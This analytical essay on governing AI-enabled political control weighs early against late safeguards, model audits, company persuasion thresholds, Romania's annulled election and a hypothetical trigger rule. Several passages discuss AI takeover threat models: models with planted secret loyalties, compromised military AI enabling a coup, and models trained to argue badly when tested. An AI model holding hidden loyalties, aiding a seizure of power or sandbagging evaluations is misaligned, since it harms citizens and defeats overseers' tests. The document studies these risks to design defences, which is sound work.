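Scharre and Lamberth find that fear of retaliation in kind restrains armies' use of weapons more than law does. Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, gassed his own people because they could not respond in kind. A government that does not expect to lose power has no similar reason to refrain from using AI to control its people.

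### The cases history leaves out

Historians mostly write about technologies that caused alarm or damage. A rule that kept a technology from becoming important leaves little to study, and so does restraint without a rule. The United States and the Soviet Union both held back from neutron bombs without signing any agreement, according to Scharre and Lamberth. Early action therefore looks rarer than it was. With so little to study, it is also hard to tell whether a ban worked or whether, as with subliminal advertising, there was nothing to prevent.

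The record of late regulation is biased the other way, toward successes. The ozone treaty is famous because it succeeded, and it exists because the governments that acted late were still able to act. The record leaves out any case in which a ruler used a technology to block every rule against it, as does the record of AI election rules.

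## Which safeguards must come first and which still work later

Safeguards against AI-enabled control have different deadlines. A court can order a new election months after a disputed one, but an inspector cannot find out how a company trained a model if nobody kept the logs. The table sorts the main safeguards by the latest stage at which a government or company can usefully introduce them.

| Latest useful stage | Safeguard | Why it can't wait longer | How it can fail |
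|---|---|---|---|
| Before the capability | Training logs and audits for secret loyalties | A compromised model could train its successors | Auditors lack access or skill |
| Before the capability | Tracking of AI chips | Chips reach owners whom nobody has recorded | Smuggling, or states that refuse to take part |
| Before deployment | Several suppliers and shared command for military AI | The army comes to depend on one supplier or commander | All the suppliers build on the same model |
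| Before deployment | Thresholds that trigger checks on a new model | Nobody can recall published weights | The test measures the wrong thing |
| After deployment | Laws against impersonation, checks on accounts, audits of chatbots' answers | Each month of delay leaves more people exposed | The operator is abroad or anonymous |
| After the harm | Investigations and repeated elections | The winner may stop obeying the courts | Weak evidence, or voters who reject the ruling |

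Safeguards against AI political persuasion can no longer come before the capability, because AI can already out-argue expert humans in writing. AI that could carry out a coup does not exist yet, so there is still time to put safeguards against it in place first.

### Stopping AI from helping someone seize power

Forethought wants developers to train models to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. Each developer would write these rules into its model specification, the document that describes how a model should behave. Several independent groups would try to make the model break them. Refusals alone would miss someone who plots a coup patiently, because many of the steps look like ordinary lobbying or staff work, so developers would also log what people ask of their models and look for patterns across many sessions.

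A rule to obey the law gives a model little guidance when two officials both claim to be the rightful president. Forethought considers three ways to settle such cases and finds a danger in each. A model that follows the intentions of whoever wrote its rules gives that author enormous power. If the model defers to a committee, that committee could stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, it may accept a loophole that any sensible official would reject. Forethought recommends testing models on a huge number of strange cases in advance. Because that will take time, there is good reason to start before a real dispute arises.

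Auditing for secret loyalties requires much more access than companies normally give outsiders. Forethought proposes giving auditors access to the model's weights, training data, and training code, along with the code's change history. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review every piece of code. After training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store it in several places. A separate team would then try to plant a secret loyalty to test whether these measures catch it.

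The fingerprint can show that nobody tampered with the model after training, but not whether someone planted a loyalty in it earlier. Audits also depend on cooperation from the people with the most to hide. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought would accept deep audits by internal teams alongside shallower external ones, so the chief executive's own employees would do the most thorough checking.

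For military AI, Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers. The AI also has to come from different developers, because having three companies build the drones is not enough if all three use one developer's AI to design and pilot them. Forethought also recommends dividing command among officers or requiring several people to approve large operations, and giving the weapons an off switch that doesn't rely on the AI.

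Using several suppliers for the army's AI systems makes a total takeover of the army much less likely but a partial one more likely. Suppose each of three independent suppliers has a 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that all three are compromised is about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised is 14%, compared with 5% for a single supplier. A partial takeover matters if, as Davidson argues, 10% of the forces could be enough for a coup while the rest did nothing. The safeguard therefore works only if the loyal systems, or the people who command them, would fight back.

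To prevent a small group from having exclusive access to powerful AI, Forethought would give the public tools that help with political strategy. It would give hacking tools first to defenders of critical systems, and keep weapons design under the supervision of several government bodies. But users who share a model are still unequal if one of them has far more computing power to run it.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It expects contracts to be more durable, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that such terms may offer little protection when the government can exclude the supplier and buy AI elsewhere. Forethought's argument about opportunists is stronger. Many people who would seize power if a chance arose may not try to create one, and even a removable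 safeguard would stop them.

### Keeping the option to restrain AI

Barnett makes five recommendations for governments that may later want to restrain AI development.

1. Track existing AI chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
2. Use export controls on chip-making equipment to keep production in few places.
3. Pay for technology that can tell whether chips are training a model or merely running one.
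4. Require developers to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, protect whistleblowers, and perhaps station inspectors inside the companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants.
5. Begin exchanging information with rival powers, above all between the United States and China.

None of these measures stops anyone from developing AI, and Barnett argues that their drawbacks today are small compared with the value of keeping the option. That is plausible for reporting and diplomacy. But steering small buyers into large data centres also concentrates control over AI, a political drawback he doesn't count.

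The reporting duties are the most useful part for preventing AI-enabled control. An employee who knows that a company is steering its chatbot's political answers can warn the public only if the law protects them. Tracking chips would do little about persuasion, and would restrain a ruler only if someone other than the ruler kept the records.

### Two companies' thresholds for persuasion

A company can set a threshold before it knows how strong its next model will be, and commit to act if a test result passes it. OpenAI used to have such a threshold for persuasion. In its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, it tracked persuasion as one of four categories of risk, each rated from low to critical, and promised not to release a model that still scored high after safeguards.

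In April 2025 OpenAI replaced that framework with a new one that no longer tracks persuasion (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's explanation that many of these risks "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI was treating persuasion as "mundane and reversible" and doubted that it would stay that way. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for also dropping its requirement to safety-test fine-tuned models. In the British experiments, this kind of extra training made models much more persuasive.

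By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Reaching a lower alert threshold indicates that a model may cross the main one before its next full assessment.

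Google DeepMind recruited 610 people to measure this, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some talked to a chatbot with instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while others read cards with common arguments on the same subject. The researchers recorded changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate money, and reported the results as odds ratios. If 40% of the chatbot group and 25% of the card readers changed their minds, for example, the odds would be 40 to 60 and 25 to 75, and the ratio would be 2.

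Gemini 3 Pro beat the cards on most measures, but its results were far below the alert threshold. It used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor but was not significantly more effective, which weakens the case for any rule that tries to limit persuasion by counting manipulative phrases.

*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports nine further Google DeepMind studies, with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. A model's success at manipulating people on one topic did not predict its success on another, and the models were least effective on health. A model that fails to change anyone's choice of dietary supplement could still be good at winning votes, so a threshold meant to protect elections needs a test of manipulation on political topics.

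Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April 2026, is the latest the company lists. It keeps the manipulation threshold, which the company still calls exploratory. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must make a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model to the public. But it can take rival models into account, so if another public model is equally manipulative and has weaker safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release adds little risk. Since open-weight models catch up within months, the threshold could lose much of its force soon after a model crosses it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the update, criticises the framework for still depending on the company's own judgement with limited outside accountability. The company has kept testing, and its *Gemini 4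 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, devotes about fifteen pages to harmful manipulation.

OpenAI has brought the subject back in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework lists harmful manipulation, including interference in elections, as one of four systemic risks. It sets levels of danger for the other three but not for manipulation, which OpenAI thinks it can handle better by monitoring a model after release than by testing it beforehand. Europe's code of practice names the same four risks, so regulators seem to have restored the category, but without a limit.

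Some evidence supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring. The experiment with hidden persuasion found that a model's effect depends heavily on how people use it, which a company learns mainly after release. But a company cannot monitor a model whose weights others have copied, and a company that wanted to steer its own users would be monitoring itself. Google DeepMind's framework similarly fails to guard against a company's own leaders. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders who might misuse a manipulative model, but neither would restrain a chief executive.

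### Adapting after a capability has spread

Societal adaptation means reducing the harm from an AI capability that is already widely available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that adaptation has to supplement limits on the models, because those limits apply to more and more people as training gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had each used more computing power to train a model than GPT-3 required.

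The framework traces harm through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Adaptation begins at the third step, and society can adapt by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the initial harm or remedying its effects. Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to a campaign that uses AI-generated media to mislead voters.

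- Governments can avoid some of the use by making election interference a crime, and platforms can require new account holders to prove they are human.
- To defend voters who see the material anyway, news outlets and platforms can attach records of where a picture came from, detect AI content and add corrections. Public campaigns can teach people to check what they see.
- If voters were misled, officials can investigate openly and, in extreme cases, hold the election again.

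Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as examples and do not claim that each one works. The evidence for them is mixed. A fact-check eliminated the liar's dividend in one experiment, but South Korea's election officials struggle to recognise fakes quickly. Proof of humanity would hinder swarms more than a label would, but it could also expose dissidents who need anonymity.

Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that societies took decades to act on the known dangers of smoking, and warn that some AI harms could become irreversible before societies adapt. Their election example assumes that courts, police and platforms still want to protect voters. When the government itself manipulates voters, most of these measures have nobody to carry them out.

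### Romania's annulled election

The most drastic late remedy is to annul an election, and Romania provides the clearest test of it. On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had been in single figures in most polls a few weeks earlier, came first in the presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. He reported spending nothing on his campaign. The Constitutional Court confirmed the first-round result on 2 December, then annulled the whole election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, when Romanians abroad were already voting.

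In between, the president had published summaries of secret intelligence. They described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in support of Georgescu in the two weeks before the vote, and one account holder who paid some $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu. The intelligence services thought a state might be behind the campaign and pointed to methods Russia had used elsewhere, but published no proof that Russia had run it. In December, the Romanian outlet Snoop reported that tax investigators had found that money from the governing National Liberal Party had funded one of the campaigns that helped Georgescu. The party denied that it had meant to promote him.

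The court objected to secret funding and to the opaque use of digital technology and artificial intelligence. But most of the methods in the intelligence summaries, such as coordinating accounts, paying influencers and copying comments, are old and needed no AI. The AI with the clearest role was TikTok's recommendation system, which chooses the videos each user sees. In its short ruling, the court did not identify any AI-written post or AI-run account that had misled voters. The Romanian case is therefore good evidence of how a democracy responds to suspected online manipulation, but we can learn little from it about what AI swarms can do.

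No one showed that the covert campaign changed the result, either. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate. If the voters the campaign won him would otherwise have stayed at home, it would have needed to supply one in six of his votes to put him in the run-off. This is conceivable for a candidate who rose so late, but he may also have risen because many voters liked his videos. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, declined to judge the facts of the Romanian case but warned that a court should not cancel an election on classified intelligence alone.

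The election authorities barred Georgescu from standing in the May 2025 rerun. George Simion, another far-right candidate, took 41% in the first round. He and Georgescu had together received 36.8% in November, so the annulment had not turned voters against the far right. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, then won the run-off with 53.6% on 65% turnout, and the court rejected Simion's request to annul that vote too.

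The rerun worked as a remedy in an important respect, since voters chose a president, most of the losing side accepted the result, and elections remained competitive. But Romania went more than five months longer without a newly elected president, and many citizens had reason to think that judges had removed the candidate they wanted. The earlier reruns that Bernardi and colleagues cite had firmer grounds. Malawi's judges saw tally sheets that officials had altered with correction fluid, and Berlin's polling stations had run out of ballot papers. Anyone could understand those faults, but online influence can't be measured by counting altered ballots.

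A government that expects to lose could make a similar accusation in bad faith. Annulment is a late remedy, but a legislature can reduce that risk by deciding before an election what evidence would justify annulment, who must publish that evidence and how quickly.

### The case against early rules

Early rules can target the wrong thing, as Texas's deepfake law and the bans on subliminal advertising did, and rules on persuasive AI could too. King separates persuasion by facts, which can help people, from manipulation that exploits their emotions and weaknesses. But facts and evidence persuaded people most in the British experiments. A ban on emotional manipulation could therefore miss the most effective method, and a limit on persuasiveness could make chatbots worse at explaining things.

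Caution can also deprive people of benefits they never learn they missed. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) recall the long argument over America's strict testing of medicines after 1962, which critics blamed for a "drug lag" that kept good medicines from patients. A strict limit on political conversation with AI could similarly deny voters help with a complicated ballot or a tool that finds common ground between opponents.

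Rules on political speech restrict legitimate speech too, which is why American judges have blocked broad deepfake laws. Governments can also use such rules against their critics. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods lets ministers order people to publish corrections. An opposition politician and an opposition party were among the first to receive such orders. An agency that decides when a chatbot is too persuasive could likewise penalize chatbots that persuade people to vote against the government.

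In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new methods slowly even when the technology improves fast. They argue that keeping powerful AI from most people would require intrusive enforcement and leave control with a few companies whose failure could harm everyone. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening many separate defences and learning more before choosing drastic measures.

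Their example of phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords, explains why they would put many defences outside the model. A request for a convincing email doesn't show whether a shop or a thief will send it, but an email filter can check the sender and the links. Similarly, an honest campaign and a foreign intelligence service could ask a model for the same letter to voters, and only its sender and distribution would show who was behind it.

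This case against broad early bans on political AI is persuasive where countries have time to learn from one election to the next. It is weaker for AI that replaces the people who could refuse a ruler's orders. Resilience depends on independent courts, a free press and officials who will act, and a ruler with such AI would try to weaken all of them. Slow adoption would help only if citizens used the time. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research finding that AI rules mostly apply late in a system's life, after designers have made choices that are hard to undo.

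Early safeguards can also restrict companies and rulers rather than what citizens can say. Examples include a duty to keep training logs and a rule that no single official may command a large robot force. If the danger never materialises, these measures will have added some paperwork and made procurement less convenient. The objections about speech hardly apply to them, though a government could still misuse the information it collects.

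### Rules that can correct themselves

Legislators can add a sunset clause, which makes a rule expire unless they renew it. This reduces the damage if they guess wrong, but California's experience with its police showed that sunset clauses suit limits on citizens and companies better than limits on the government.

A legislature can also pass a rule in advance that imposes a specified duty only once a chosen measurement passes a set level. This avoids restricting a capability that never arrives, and legislators don't have to pass a law just when companies have the most to lose. However, Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that researchers cannot yet translate scores into levels of risk. For a catastrophic danger, a trigger that goes off too late could be worse than none, because it would have falsely reassured people.

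Kornbluh focuses on the agency that would carry out such rules. She wants Congress to write companies' main duties into law and set a deadline for technical experts to work out the details. If the agency missed the deadline, a default rule would take effect. Congress did this in 1984, when it threatened to ban dumping untreated hazardous waste on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency set standards in time. Such a default makes delay harmful to the industry, which otherwise often benefits from it.

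Her agency would have its own funding, and government-assigned testers would check models before release. The current American testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules.

These suits matter because an agency's speed helps whoever controls it. Kornbluh notes that the Supreme Court has allowed the president to dismiss the heads of most independent agencies. Under a president who wanted to use AI against opponents, a fast agency could be dangerous, or it could do nothing. If it did nothing, outside enforcers and automatic deadlines would still work. Her examples also show which risks worry legislators. Senator Mark Kelly's plan, which she praises, would set hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and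 loss of control, but not for political manipulation.

### A trigger rule for persuasive AI

The following hypothetical rule shows how a legislature might apply these ideas to AI persuasion. Most of its numbers come from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

To measure how well each new model from a large developer can persuade voters, an independent tester first trains it further to persuade, since a campaign could do the same. The tester then randomly assigns voters either to a conversation in which the model argues for one side of a ballot proposal or to a conversation about something else. A month later, both groups rate the proposal from 0 to 100. The tester repeats this with several proposals so that the result doesn't depend on one subject.

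The rule takes effect if the conversation still moves opinion by more than 5 points after a month. If about 40% of the effect lasts that long, as it did with GPT-4o, the British average would fall from 9.4 points to about 3.8, below the 5-point threshold, while the estimate for the most persuasive combination would fall from 15.9 points to about 6.4, still above it.

Within 30 days, the developer must start keeping records of large customers who use the model for political campaigns, and show auditors any hidden instructions about politics. It must also wait 90 days before publishing the weights, so that platforms and election offices can prepare. These duties apply automatically if the regulator doesn't issue detailed rules in time, and they end after two years unless a new test confirms the result.

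**The errors.** Chance can push a result across the line in either direction. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and each group has *n* people, the typical random error in the difference between the groups is:

25 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

| People in each group | Chance of a false alarm if the true effect is 3.8 | Chance of a miss if the true effect is 6.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 19% |
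| 2,000 | 6% | 4% |

Even with 2,000 people in each group, a regulator that tested ten harmless models a year would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring a second test to confirm the first would reduce that to about 4%, but would raise the chance of missing a dangerous model from 4% to 8%.

A larger sample can't correct a badly chosen comparison. Comparing the chatbot with a leaflet, as Google DeepMind does with its cards, would show a much smaller effect, because written messages also persuaded people in the British experiments. A developer would have good reason to lobby for that comparison. The test also measures the effect on people who have agreed to pay attention. Hidden persuasion in everyday use had far less effect, so the rule could restrict a model that does little harm in practice. It could also miss a chatbot that slowly gains influence over someone who has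 confided in it for years.

Developers might train a model to argue badly whenever it seems to be in a test. The tester's own training would undo some of that, but probably not all. The rule would also miss some models. Assuming the same rate of fading, the small Llama model that researchers tuned for persuasion would score about 3.6 and pass. A threshold of 3.5 would catch it, but would also catch the average system in the British experiments. The Llama model's weights are also already public.
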